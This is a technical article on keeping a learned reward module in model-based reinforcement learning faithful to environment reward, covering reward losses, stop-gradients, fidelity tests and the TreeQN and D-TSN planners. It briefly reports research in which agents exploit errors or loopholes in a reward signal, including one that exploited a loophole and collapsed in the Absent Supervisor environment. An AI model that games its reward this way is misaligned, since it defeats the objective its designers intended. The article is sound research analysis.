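# Keeping a Learned Reward Module Tied to Environment Reward: Reward Losses, Stop-Gradients and Separate Training Phases

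## How a reward module can be tied to environment reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by acting. At each step the agent observes its environment, takes an action and receives a number, the environment reward. Its task is to collect as much reward as possible over time. Many agents learn only which actions lead to high reward. Model-based agents also learn to predict what will follow from an action, including the reward. The component that predicts the reward is the reward module, which papers often call the reward head or the reward predictor.

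The reward module is meant to output the reward that the environment would return in the same situation, and its reward fidelity is how closely it does so. The module sits inside a larger network, and much of the training serves other purposes, such as choosing good actions. Training on those other objectives can reduce fidelity, and this loss is called drift.

### The parts of an agent and how gradients train them

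Murphy (2025) describes the usual layout in *Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the field. An encoder turns the current observation, such as a screen image, into a latent state, a list of numbers that the other modules take as input. A transition function takes the latent state and an action and outputs the next latent state. The reward module predicts the reward from the same two inputs. Together, these three parts form the world model. A separate critic estimates the value V of a latent state, which is the total reward expected from there on, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. An actor chooses the actions, though some agents have no actor and instead use the world model to search for the best action.

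One equation joins the reward module to the critic. The action value Q of taking an action in a state is

Q = r + γV,

where r is the reward for that action and V is the value of the state it leads to. An agent can compute Q with its own predictions in place of r and V, compare the Q of several actions and take the highest. It can also chain predictions together, feeding each predicted latent state back into the transition function. The result is an imagined rollout, a sequence of states and rewards that the world model generates without any action in the environment, and an actor and critic can train on such rollouts.

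A loss measures how wrong an output was, and its gradient gives the rate at which the loss would rise as each adjustable weight in the network increased. Each training step moves every weight slightly against its gradient. The gradient calculation works backwards from the loss through every operation that produced the output, so a loss on one output changes all the modules upstream of it. Q is the reward module's output plus γ times the value estimate. If the loss compares Q with a target, the reward module therefore receives the gradient at full strength and the value estimate receives it multiplied by γ, regardless of which of the two was wrong. Training every module together on the error of a final output such as Q is called end-to-end training.

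### Why anyone wants the reward module to keep its meaning

If people can read and edit the reward module, they can see what the agent is planning for and, in principle, change the plan. Many current methods teach safe behaviour by adjusting the weights of the policy, the part that selects actions. In *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malomgré and Simoens (2026) object that the result is opaque, hard to edit and difficult to reuse in another system. They propose learning reward artefacts separately from the policy, so that people can audit and patch them. *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a later method that changes the reward an agent receives only where outside evidence indicates that it should change. The paper also warns that a policy in training searches for high reward and will exploit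 errors in the reward signal if it can.

*The Pointer Resolution Problem*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a more ambitious version of the idea for systems that have no labelled reward module: find the system's internal concept for what people want, find its internal search process, and rewire the search to aim at that concept. One problem the post raises is that interpretability tools would have to identify the right concepts robustly. This work seems unnecessary for an agent with a reward module, since the objective already has a label and a place in the network, but the label is useful only while the module's output still tracks environment reward.

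### A missing reward loss

Suppose an action has a true reward of 2 and leads to a state of value 10, with γ = 0.9. Its action value is 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11. If the only loss is the squared difference between the agent's Q and the target 11, many pairs of predicted reward and value bring that loss to zero.

| Reward output | Value output | Q | Loss on Q | Squared reward loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
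| 11 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 81 |
| −7 | 20 | 11 | 0 | 81 |
| 6.08 | 5.47 | 11 | 0 | 16.6 |

The last row shows where gradient descent stops if both outputs start at zero and training adjusts them directly. The reward output gets more of the correction because its gradient is not multiplied by 0.9. Ordinary training therefore finds the split nearest to the starting values, whether or not it is the true one.

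A reward-prediction loss distinguishes these rows because it compares the module's output directly with the observed environment reward. The loss is 81 for each of the two extreme pairs, since 11 and −7 are both 9 away from 2.

The wrong pairs do no harm to the choice between actions, because Q is right. They do harm to a person who reads or edits the module. Someone who finds −7 in the reward output will conclude that the agent already counts this action as a cost. If that person wants the action to earn nothing and sets the output to 0, the intended Q is 0.9 × 10 = 9, but the agent computes 0.9 × 20 = 18, and an edit meant to make the action less attractive has made it much more so. With the pair (11, 0) the same edit takes Q down to 0. (Agents whose Q is right while their parts are wrong are the subject of a theory called value equivalence.)

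Training the critic on correct targets can also tie the reward output to environment reward, without a reward loss. If the critic learns the correct value of 10 for that same next state, the reward output must be 11 − 9 = 2 for Q to equal 11. This depends on the target being accurate, though. If the critic stayed at 12, the reward output would move to 0.2 while Q stayed at 11, and critics commonly train on targets that they partly estimate themselves.

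### Two losses on one latent state

A reward-prediction loss does not settle the matter when the reward module and the critic read the same latent state. Let the latent state be a single number z. The reward module outputs 2z and its target is 2; the critic outputs 4z and its target is 5. The reward wants z = 1 and the value wants z = 1.25. With equal squared losses, training minimises

(2z − 2)² + (4z − 5)²,

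and the minimum lies at z = 1.2. The value output is then 4.8, close to its target, and the reward output is 2.4, which is 20 percent too high. The critic pulls harder because its output changes twice as fast with z.

In this example, the reward module multiplied its input by 2 throughout, and its output drifted because its input did. Keeping the module fixed is therefore not enough to keep its meaning fixed. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes a design in which a hard-wired module that training cannot change computes the immediate cost (the counterpart of reward), and a trainable critic predicts future costs. The same drift can affect a hard-wired module if its input is a latent state that is still being trained.

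A stop-gradient blocks this path. It passes a number forward unchanged, but the gradient calculation treats that number as a constant, so no training signal flows back through it. With a stop-gradient between z and the critic, the critic still reads z, but the critic's loss no longer changes it. The reward loss alone then sets z = 1, and the reward output is exactly 2. The critic becomes less accurate, with an output of 4 against a target of 5, and the sum of the two losses rises from 0.2 to 1.

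That error arises only because the critic's multiplier was fixed at 4. Real output layers have trainable weights, and if the critic can learn to multiply by 5 instead, both targets are met at z = 1 with or without a stop-gradient. For one state, an adaptable output layer therefore removes the error, and any drift lasts only as long as the layer lags behind the latent state. It may lag for much of training, because the critic's targets move whenever the agent's behaviour improves.

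The conflict between the reward and value losses becomes permanent when the latent state is too small to fit both. Suppose the example has a second state, so that both states have reward 2 but their values are 5 and 10, and the latent state is a single number. The reward and value outputs are each a learned multiple of that number, with no constant term. Predicting the rewards correctly requires the two states to have equal latent numbers, while predicting the values requires one number to be twice the other, so no choice of multipliers fits both. Joint training settles on reward outputs of about 1.25 and 2.39 instead of 2 and 2. A stop-gradient that prevents the critic's loss from changing the latent state restores both reward outputs to 2, but the critic then outputs 7.5 for both states. A second latent number would allow both predictions to be exact. How often large networks are this short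 of capacity is an empirical question, but Murphy treats it as normal that an agent's model cannot represent its environment fully, in which case the losses determine what the model leaves out.

### Three design choices

The examples point to three decisions, which designers can make separately.

The most basic way to tie a reward module to environment reward is to give it its own reward-prediction loss. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a typical agent trained on the unweighted sum of separate losses for value, next state, reward and episode termination. A reward loss also constrains the latent state. In Murphy's formal condition, some function of the latent state and the action must give the same expected reward as the agent's whole history would, so the encoder has to keep whatever the reward depends on. When reward is sparse,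 with 0 returned at almost every step, the loss carries little information, and Murphy notes that reward and value losses can then provide too little signal for fast learning.

A second decision concerns which gradients from the actor and critic reach the reward module or the latent state it reads. A stop-gradient at the module's output prevents a loss on Q from splitting the credit wrongly, but the module then needs a reward loss to train it. A stop-gradient between the latent state and the critic prevents the drift from 2 to 2.4. Actor training raises the predicted return, and if its gradients reach the world model, the easiest way to raise the prediction may be to make the model more optimistic. To prevent this, the practical algorithm in *Algorithmic Framework for Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantees* (2018) applies a stop-gradient to the learned dynamics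 model wherever it appears in the predicted return, so that improving the policy changes only the policy.

Designers also choose whether to train the reward module in a separate phase. The 2018 algorithm alternates between improving the policy against the model, as if it were a fixed simulator, and improving the model on prediction error. Others train the reward module once and freeze it, which prevents drift but also prevents correction. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tests freezing in environments where the observed reward has a loophole that an agent can exploit. The reward model was frozen at the end of pretraining, while the actor and critic kept learning from its output. This was sufficient where the early data had already taught the model the reward that the designers intended. In an environment called Absent Supervisor it had not,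 and the agent exploited the loophole and collapsed. The model was frozen because further training would have fitted it to the loophole too, since a module can match environment reward without matching what people want.

### Four tests of fidelity

Papers on these agents mostly report the score, which is the total reward the agent collects. A higher score is not itself evidence of fidelity, because an agent with the pair (−7, 20) plays exactly as well as one with (2, 10), and an agent may rank its actions correctly even if every reward prediction is wrong. Supporting a claim about fidelity requires measuring the reward module, and four such measurements are worth distinguishing.

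#### Error on held-out data

The simplest test compares the module's output with the environment reward on recorded steps held out from its training. This takes little compute and catches large drift, but it can make a bad module look accurate. If one step in a thousand has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0, a module that always outputs 0 has a mean squared error of only 0.001, even though it has not learned which steps are rewarded.

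Held-out data from the same source as the training data also cannot show what the module is computing. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), a reward model fitted directly to the true reward matched it closely on transitions from its training environment. But a map of its sensitivity to each pixel suggested that it had learned a different rule, which depended almost entirely on the state after the action. When the researchers added a second goal block, the model's outputs differed significantly from the true reward. A policy trained on those outputs still performed well, so good performance doesn't show that the reward model is accurate. In another altered environment, the same model would have led the agent to an object that destroys the goal, giving a true return of zero.

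#### Error under other policies

A reward module should also be accurate for actions the agent does not usually take, because a planner has to compare them. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, defines learning as off-policy when the data come from a different policy than the one under study. The corresponding fidelity test measures reward error under policies that did not collect the training data.

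In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) ran this kind of test on MuZero, an agent that learned Go, chess, shogi and Atari games by planning in a learned model. They took an action sequence, summed the discounted rewards that the model predicted along it, and compared the sum with the discounted rewards from the environment, without using the critic. For the agent's own behaviour, the error was close to zero over short horizons and grew with the horizon. In all three environments, the error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. The agents still performed well when they planned, partly because the search favours actions to which the policy already gives high probability, where the predictions are better. The test does not separate errors in the reward module from errors in the transition function, which may give the reward module the wrong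 latent state.

More data may not help detect a wrong model. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that in some environments, a multi-step reward-prediction loss almost always fails to detect one. In the construction, the policy under evaluation visits each state-action pair at most twice as often as the data do, so coverage looks ample at each step. But the data lack that policy's complete action sequences, and the chance of detecting the wrong model shrinks exponentially with the horizon.

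#### Error on imagined states

Agents that learn or plan inside a world model apply the reward module to states that the model generated, some of which could never occur in the environment. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) illustrates the problem with a small video game in which a ship fires bullets at targets. Each shot gives a reward of −1, a hit gives 10 and a bullseye gives 20, and the size of the explosion on the screen shows whether a hit was a bullseye. A transition function that uses only a small patch around each pixel draws impossible explosions. Data from real states cannot determine the reward for these images, so a reward function can assign them any value and still be perfectly accurate in the environment.

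Talvitie runs the model and the environment side by side with the same actions and, at each step, compares the reward module's output on the imagined state with the environment's reward. He calls the gap the hallucinated reward error and proves that it bounds the error in the planner's values more tightly than the usual sum of reward error and transition error does. In experiments with the flawed transition function, planning failed with a hand-written reward function that was correct for every real screen, and it did poorly with a module trained only on real screens. With a module trained on the imagined screens, performance came close to that of planning with a perfect model, but only when the transition function had also been trained on imagined states.

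Both reward functions have a drawback for anyone who wants a readable objective. The hand-written function matched environment reward perfectly on the held-out test but led to poor planning. The learned module led to good planning, but it had learned to reward images that do not exist in the environment, because in that particular model they represent a hit.

*Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) splits the reward error on an imagined state into a part from the mismatched latent state and a part from the reward module itself. Over a rollout, the module's own error adds up in proportion to the horizon, while a one-step transition error can grow with the horizon's square. In *On Training in Imagination*, Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) bound the error in predicted return by a weighted sum of the worst reward error and the worst transition error. If γ = 0.9, the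 reward and the next state change no faster than their inputs do, and the policy ignores the state, the weights are 10 for the reward error and 90 for the transition error. The bound held in all 525 of their test cases, but it was typically 29 times the actual gap on one benchmark and 286 times on the other. More usefully for drift, they also show that random reward errors that average to zero leave the direction of policy training correct on average, whereas a systematic bias that varies with the policy's actions, such as the drift in the second worked example, remains however many rollouts one averages.

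#### Whether behaviour follows an edit

The other three tests measure the module's accuracy but not whether the agent uses it. An actor and critic that learned everything from recorded rewards could ignore even a perfectly accurate module, and editing the module would then not change the agent's behaviour. The direct test is to alter the module's output for some situation and check whether the agent's behaviour changes as the new objective requires.

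Most published experiments study this indirectly, by changing the environment's reward in one place and letting the agent update its own module. *The LoCA Regret* (2020) introduced the set-up, and MuZero fell well short of ideal behaviour on it despite its high Atari scores. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) refined it. The environment has two end points, with rewards of 4 and 2, and the agent learns to head for the first from almost everywhere. Then the reward at the first drops to 1, and for a while the agent experiences only the small area around it. An agent that plans with its reward module should now go to the second end point from everywhere else, without revisiting it first.

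PlaNet and DreamerV2, two agents that learn world models from images, did not adapt to a local change in the environment's reward. Wan and colleagues mapped DreamerV2's reward predictions and found that they were inaccurate whether or not the agent kept its old experience in memory. When it did, its prediction for the first end point stayed too high. When they cleared the memory, that prediction became correct, but the network forgot the rewards elsewhere and its predictions there became badly wrong. Correcting the reward module was enough to fix the problem. In *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023), DreamerV2 discarded old experience only where it was close to new experience. It then learned a reward of about 1 for the first end point, kept its predictions for the rest of the space, and came close to optimal behaviour. Agents in *Partial Models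 for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) also adapted, by using different models for different parts of the space, while regular PlaNet and Dreamer agents failed again.

An agent can learn the reward accurately and still fail to adapt when it changes. Wan and colleagues also compared three simple agents that store their predictions in tables, in a grid world where all three performed about equally before the change. One of them learned the reward for each single step, as the successful agent did, so it could record the drop from 4 to 1 correctly. But it updated its values only for the state it was currently in, so the drop never affected its values beyond the area around the first end point. When tested from the rest of the grid, it mostly moved back and forth and reached neither end point.

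## Tree planners trained with and without a reward loss: TreeQN and D-TSN

Some agents plan inside the neural network, which looks ahead using its own transition, reward and value modules. Every step of the look-ahead is differentiable, so a loss on the final output can train the reward module without giving it observed rewards to match. TreeQN (2017) and D-TSN (2024) are planners of this kind that add a reward-prediction loss, and both were tested with and without it. Two of the earlier planners on which they were based had no such loss.

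### Earlier planners

Value iteration is a classical planning algorithm. It starts with a rough value for every state, computes the Q of each action as reward plus discounted next value, sets each state's value to its best Q, and repeats until the values settle. Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016) observed in *Value Iteration Networks* that on a grid, one round has the same form as a layer of an image-processing network. Their network turns a picture of the map into a reward map with one number per cell. Small learned filters, one for each action, combine the rewards and values of neighbouring cells into Q values, and the maximum over actions gives each cell's new value. After a fixed number of rounds, the Q values at the agent's position go to a final layer that picks the move.

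In the main grid-world experiment, the network was trained on optimal moves for maps with random obstacles. The loss depended only on the network's choice of move, and training used no reward values. On new 28 × 28 maps, the network reached the goal without hitting an obstacle 97% of the time, compared with 74.2% for an ordinary image network.

Tamar and colleagues also plot the learned reward map for one sample grid. It is very negative at obstacles, very positive at the goal and slightly negative everywhere else, which is close to what a person would write by hand. In a separate reinforcement-learning experiment, they set the environment's rewards to +1 at the goal, −1 for a hole and −0.01 for any other step. The plot is good evidence that the network learned a sensible plan, but it doesn't show that the reward values are right, and this training could not have determined them. Doubling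 every reward doubles every value but leaves the best move unchanged, and the final layer can absorb the change of scale. Changing the sign of both the reward map and the filter weights that multiply it also leaves every Q the same. Tamar and colleagues describe the learned rewards and transitions as "not necessarily the true rewards and transitions in the task".

According to a footnote, the filters are the same at every cell, so the transitions can't represent a wall that blocks a move. The network still planned successful routes by shaping the reward to compensate. Part of the large negative number at an obstacle may therefore reflect blocked movement rather than reward. The compensation was incomplete, at least in harder settings. *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners* (2021) found that assuming every action is available everywhere was detrimental, with the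 planner often getting stuck in a local peak of its own value function. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024), a thesis that covers the same design, also calls the assumption problematic.

One experiment in the 2016 paper compares learning with and without labels. The task was to find paths across Mars terrain from overhead photographs. The value iteration network, which had no obstacle labels, succeeded on 84.8% of the test cases. A planner that used an obstacle classifier, trained separately on true labels from elevation data, succeeded on 90.3%. The labels were for obstacles rather than rewards, but they similarly tie an intermediate map to something measured.

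Another way to fix the meaning of the reward is to supply it. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) uses as a baseline an earlier method by Shah and colleagues, which first trains a value iteration network on tasks with known rewards, then infers the reward behind new behaviour by gradient descent through the trained planner. Because the rewards are given during training, the network learns how behaviour depends on reward rather than learning its own reward to fit the behaviour.

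End-to-end training can even favor an inaccurate model. *QMDP-Net* (Karkus, Hsu and Lee, 2017) built an approximate planning algorithm for partially observable environments into a network and trained the whole network. The trained network sometimes did better than the algorithm it encodes. One plausible reason is that training makes the model inaccurate in ways that compensate for the algorithm's approximations.

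Silver, van Hasselt and colleagues (2016), in *The Predictron*, took the idea furthest. The predictron only predicts values and does not choose actions. It rolls an internal model forward and adds up the internal rewards and discounts, which for two steps gives

g = r₁ + γ₁(r₂ + γ₂v₂).

The loss compares g with the return observed in the environment. An internal step need not correspond to a time step. In one maze task, the network had to predict the cells that a fixed policy would visit, and a single planning step often added several of the policy's moves. A reward-prediction loss would be hard to define here because no observed reward corresponds to r₁. Silver and colleagues present this as an advantage, and note that one abstract step could have a higher value than any real reward.

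When the researchers fixed the internal rewards at 0 and the discounts at 1, prediction error was much higher in both the mazes and a simulated game of pool. So a network can depend heavily on a reward output that doesn't correspond to anything in the environment.

Value prediction networks went back to observed rewards. *Value Prediction Network* (Oh, Singh and Lee, 2017) describes its agent as a grounded predictron because each step of the rollout corresponds to a transition in the environment. (The steps are options, actions that can last several time steps, such as walking to the next junction.) For each step, the training loss adds the squared errors in the predicted value, reward and discount, with equal weight. The value loss applies to the value module's output, which does not include the reward, so it does not train the reward module directly, although both losses train the encoder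 and the transition function that the reward module depends on.

Oh and colleagues also trained the reward and discount module on an additional million transitions from a random policy in a navigation task, which is relevant to how accurate the module is under other policies. Performance improved slightly, which they attributed to the extra data reducing a bias towards the agent's own behaviour. They did not report reward error before and after. Their main results are scores, such as an average of 9.29 in the navigation task against 8.66 for a deep Q-network (DQN), which outputs Q values without a model. Their pictures of Atari plans show one number per plan, the predicted rewards plus the discounted final value, so a reader can't tell how much of it came from the reward module.

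### How TreeQN computes an action value

Farquhar, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2017), in *TreeQN and ATreeC*, objected that value prediction networks use their search tree to choose actions and build training targets but do not backpropagate through it. TreeQN builds a small tree of predicted futures each time it estimates a Q value, and backpropagates through the whole tree.

The encoder turns the last few screens into a latent state. For each action, the transition function produces the next latent state using two layers. The first is shared by all actions and models changes that happen regardless of what the agent does, and the second is specific to the action. Before each transition, the network rescales the latent state to length 1 so that its size stays the same at every depth. The reward module, a small two-layer network, takes a latent state and outputs one predicted reward per action.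 Repeating these steps to a depth of two gives a tree of all two-step action sequences. A linear value module scores each imagined state.

The backup then works from the leaves to the root. Each action's Q is r + γV. The V of an intermediate state mixes the value module's direct estimate with a weighted average of the Q values one level further down, and the weights are a softmax of those same Q values. If two actions have Q values of 3 and 1, the softmax gives them weights of 0.88 and 0.12, so the average is 2.76, while the maximum is 3. Farquhar and colleagues used this average instead of a hard maximum so that the gradient reaches every branch.

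It also has an odd effect on the reward module. The backed-up value rises at a rate of 1.09 with the better action's Q and falls at a rate of 0.09 with the worse action's Q, because raising the worse action's Q shifts weight towards that action. So when the final Q is below its target, training lowers the worse action's predicted reward, even though the data gave no evidence that this reward was too high.

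#### The reward-grounding loss

To tie the reward module to the environment, Farquhar and colleagues added a loss on its outputs:

L = L_Q + η_r Σ (r̂ − r)².

L_Q is the usual squared error on Q, r̂ is a predicted reward, r is the observed one, and η_r scales the second term. The sum runs over the levels of the tree, but only along the actions the agent took, since only their rewards are observed. In a game with four actions and a tree of depth two, the Q of the chosen action depends on five predicted rewards, one for the action itself and four for the possible next actions. The reward loss has a target for two of them. The other three are trained at that step only through L_Q, though the module's weights are shared and other steps will cover other actions.

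The weight matters because L_Q still reaches the reward module. In the earlier example with a critic stuck at 12, the Q loss alone moved the reward output to 0.2 when the true reward was 2. With a depth-one tree and the critic still stuck, adding the reward loss moves the best reward output to

r̂ = 2 − 1.8 / (1 + η_r).

At η_r = 1 this is 1.1, and at η_r = 10 it is 1.84, so the reward loss reduces the drift but doesn't eliminate it. A stop-gradient on the reward output inside L_Q would eliminate the drift in this example, but TreeQN is designed to train everything through the tree.

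#### The Seaquest sweep

Farquhar and colleagues varied two loss weights on one Atari game, Seaquest. The first, η_r, weights the reward loss. The second, η_s, weights a loss that compares each imagined latent state with the encoding of the state the agent actually reached. An intermediate η_r improved the final return, but the latent-state loss brought no benefit. All later experiments used η_r = 1 and η_s = 0.

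The TreeQN paper's explanation is based on the target for Q, which in its version of Q-learning is the sum of up to five observed rewards plus a discounted estimate of what follows. Observed rewards are part of this target and predicted rewards are part of the estimate, so learning to predict reward is part of the main task. The latent-state loss trains the model to predict something that isn't in the target, and may pull the representation away from what the main task needs.

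This is a good argument about performance, because it explains why the two losses need not conflict, since the correct reward and the correct value together satisfy both. It is a weaker argument that the learned reward will match the environment reward. The losses agree when the value estimates are right, but during most of training they are wrong, and the formula above then gives 1.1 instead of 2. The latent state also has to serve both losses. The values of η_r that helped were in the middle of the range, which fits such a trade-off, though a very large η_r could also harm learning simply by making the gradients larger.

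The sweep's more basic limit here is that it measured return, not reward error. Training computes the reward error at every step, as the second term of the loss, so plotting it against η_r would have taken almost no extra work. Without that plot, the published results don't show whether a given weight made the reward module accurate or only slightly less inaccurate while improving the latent state for estimating Q.

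The later Atari results don't isolate the reward loss either, because every TreeQN in the comparison was trained with it (η_r = 1). At its better depth, TreeQN beat Farquhar and colleagues' own DQN in eight of nine games. On Seaquest, a tree of depth one scored 9,302 against DQN's 3,465. They also tested a wider DQN and a deeper one to control for network size. Depth one often did about as well as depth two. They concluded that splitting Q into a reward and a next-state value is useful across a broad range of tasks, and attributed part of the gain on a box-pushing puzzle to the two parts being easier to learn separately.

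The paper's second agent, ATreeC, depends more on the reward loss to keep its reward module's outputs tied to environment reward. It applies a softmax to the tree's Q values to get action probabilities and trains these as an actor, while a separate critic estimates the values used in training. The actor's loss depends only on differences between Q values. Adding 5 to every output of the reward module raises all the Q values at the root by the same amount, which leaves the policy unchanged. Only the reward loss distinguishes the shifted module from the original.

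#### Plans that the agent did not follow

Farquhar and colleagues inspected the trees and found that the scores sometimes made sense, with better action sequences scoring above poorer ones. But the agents frequently did not take the actions on the highest-scored branches. They concluded that the trees' interpretability was limited, since they had found no way to ground the model's components strongly without losing performance.

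This is the most direct evidence in the paper on whether a person could read the plan, and it is discouraging. However, it doesn't show which part of the model is at fault, because a branch's score combines predicted rewards, predicted latent states and a value, and any of them could be wrong. An agent that replans at every step may also have good reason to change its plan, because one step later its tree reaches one step further. Oh and colleagues found that the initial plans of value prediction networks did not always match the path they took either, and attributed this to replanning. Inaccurate predicted rewards would make such switches more common, but they could still occur with a perfectly accurate reward module, and the inspection doesn't show how many of them inaccurate rewards caused.

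### D-TSN and its four losses

A full tree grows exponentially with depth, which kept TreeQN to two or three levels. *Differentiable Tree Search Network* (Mittal and Lee, 2024) replaced the full tree with a search that expands only promising branches. D-TSN has the same four modules as TreeQN: encoder, transition, reward and value. At each search step it scores every unexpanded state by its path value, which is the sum of predicted rewards on the path to that state plus the value module's estimate of the state. It samples one state, with higher-scored states more likely to be chosen, and predicts the result of every action from it. After ten steps, it backs the values up to the root with a hard maximum. D-TSN samples because, if it always expanded the top-scored state, a tiny change in the weights could produce a different tree and a jump in the loss.

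The agents learned from a fixed set of 1,000 recorded trajectories per task, without further interaction. D-TSN is trained with four losses. The first compares the Q value from the search with the return that followed in the recording. The second lowers the Q values of actions that are not in the recordings, which offline training tends to overestimate. The other two are a reward-prediction loss and a transition loss, which compares the predicted next latent state with an encoding of the next observation. Each loss has its own weight, tuned by grid search.

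Recorded returns are a better anchor than TreeQN's targets because they are sums of real rewards. They do not depend on the critic's current estimates, so they stay fixed during training.

The main test was navigation in a 20 × 20 grid. A robot started inside a central hall and had to reach a goal outside it. The training maps had two exits from the hall, and the harder test had only one, which required longer detours.

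| Agent | Reward loss | Transition loss | What the Q loss trains through | Success, two exits | Success, one exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free Q-network | No | No | One-step look-ahead | 94.5% | 47.1% |
| TreeQN, depth 2 | Yes | No | Two-step tree | 95.4% | 51.8% |
| Independently trained modules | Yes | Yes | Value module, no search | 93.2% | 86.9% |
| D-TSN without auxiliary losses | No | No | Full search | not reported | 91.1% |
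| D-TSN | Yes | Yes | Full search | 99.0% | 99.3% |

Mittal and Lee built their "model-free" agent from the same modules, so despite its name it also computes Q as a predicted reward plus a predicted next value. It has no reward or transition loss, so its reward module is trained only through Q.

The agent with independently trained modules uses all four losses, but during training it computes Q directly from the value module, and it runs the search only at test time. On the one-exit maps, its success rate fell from 86.9% with 10 search steps to 84.6% with 20 and 80.4% with 50. D-TSN, trained with 10 steps, rose from 99.3% to 99.4% and 99.6% at the same search lengths. A longer search through an imperfect model has more chances to find a route that exists only in the model, and joint training seems to have removed most of those routes.

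Mittal and Lee use navigation to explain how joint training can correct planning errors. The navigation data came from an optimal policy, which never walks into walls, so a model trained on the data alone has no examples of collisions. The search may then plan a shortcut through a wall. In joint training, the search also does this while the model is still learning. The resulting Q is higher than the recorded return, and gradient descent lowers the overestimated values until the search avoids such states.

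### Where the correction goes

The Q loss does not isolate the module that caused the false shortcut. Suppose the search overestimates a route by 8, and the route consists of three imagined steps and a final value. D-TSN does not discount, so the three predicted rewards and the final value all enter Q with a weight of 1. If training adjusted these outputs directly, each would drop by 2. The reward module's share of the correction grows with the length of the route. In the real network the weights are shared and the split would differ, but training would still push the outputs in the same direction.

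Whether this counts as drift depends on the rewards the environment would give. If a collision brings a penalty, a lower predicted reward is more accurate at the wall but not on the steps before it. The reward loss can't determine whether the prediction at the wall is correct, because it applies only to recorded transitions and the recordings have no collisions. For the same reason, both agents could have very low error on held-out recordings even if their reward modules differed completely at the walls.

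D-TSN scores better than the independent agent but may have a less faithful reward module. In the independent agent, only the reward loss trains the reward module's output, whereas in D-TSN corrections to Q also change it. The independent module should therefore be at least as faithful on the recorded transitions, yet its agent failed on 13.1% of the one-exit maps, against 0.7% for D-TSN. The comparison of fidelity is an inference from the design, and neither the 2017 paper nor the 2024 paper gives a figure for reward error.

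The effect of the reward loss on performance is also less certain than the drop from 99.3% to 91.1% suggests, because that ablation removed the reward and transition losses together. The paper's appendix also calls the penalty on unrecorded actions "auxiliary", so the ablated agent may have been trained without that penalty too. The transition loss could account for the whole difference. TreeQN, which has a reward loss but no transition loss, did only 4.7 points better on one-exit maps than the agent with neither. This is only weak evidence for that explanation, because TreeQN also searched much less deeply than D-TSN. Two more runs, each with one of the losses switched off, would have separated their effects.

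Mittal and Lee also tested on Procgen, a set of 16 games that generate new levels for each episode. They did not run the ablation of the auxiliary losses there, so there is no second task to check against. They scored each agent by how far it exceeded the model-free agent, in units of the model-free agent's standard deviation. D-TSN averaged 0.31, TreeQN 0.22 and the independent agent 0.11. The conference version, *Learning to Search from Demonstration Sequences* (Mittal, Kang and Lee, 2025), adds an arithmetic puzzle, the Game of 24, and finds the method especially effective when the agent learns a latent world model jointly with the search. That strengthens the case for joint training as a way to get good decisions, but not as a way to keep the reward module readable.

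### Newer planners that measure their own objective

Recent work on differentiable planners pays more attention to the gap between predicted and real outcomes, though the objective is often not a reward module fitted to environment reward. *CriticJEPA* (2026) studies a planner that adjusts its actions by gradient descent to reduce a predicted cost, the distance in latent space between the imagined final state and a goal. On 720 planning problems, the predicted cost kept falling over 90 optimisation steps, while the planner's optimism about it nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7. The search was finding errors in the model, much as D-TSN's independent baseline did.

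The same paper makes a point that also applies to reward modules. If the planner picks from a fixed list of plans, only differences in error between plans matter, because an error shared by all of them leaves the ranking unchanged. A gradient-based planner is more vulnerable because it also responds to how the error changes with the actions, and even a small error can change steeply. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (2026) reaches a related conclusion by experiment, that gains in planning follow a decision-based measure, which the paper calls the DRR, more closely than they follow prediction error. It recommends reporting the DRR on fixed sets of plans that the agent has actually executed. This is sensible advice for someone choosing a model to plan with. But for someone who wants to read the reward itself, an error of +5 on every plan still makes the predictions wrong,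 even though it doesn't matter for the DRR's purpose.

Other recent work keeps the search's gradients away from the question. The planner in *Inference Time Policy Optimization for Offline RL with Differentiable World Models* (2026) learns a reward model from recorded rewards, next to a learned simulator whose outputs are differentiable with respect to states and actions. Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, train the planning procedure itself by passing gradients through a pretrained world model. (Agents that plan in frozen models have a section of their own below.)

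*Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026) comes closest to testing reward fidelity. Its agent, MPAIL2, never sees the environment's reward and has to infer one. The researchers compared the inferred reward of each newly collected episode with the episode's true return, using the Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree. Late in training, the agent's plain policy began to outperform its planner. A degraded inferred reward would have been an obvious explanation, but its correlation with true return had not dropped, so the researchers traced the reversal to the planner's search. They also tested a variant in which the gradients of the reward and value losses reach the encoder, rescaled at each update to match the gradient of the latent-prediction loss so that neither dominates.

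A rank correlation over whole episodes is a loose test of a reward module. It stays at 1 even if every predicted reward is ten times too large, and it can't detect a module that assigns the right total reward to the wrong steps. This test suits an inferred reward, which has no natural scale. TreeQN and D-TSN train on observed rewards, so their predictions can be compared with the environment's rewards step by step and in the same units, which is a stricter test.

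## A model trained only for return: Optimal Model Design

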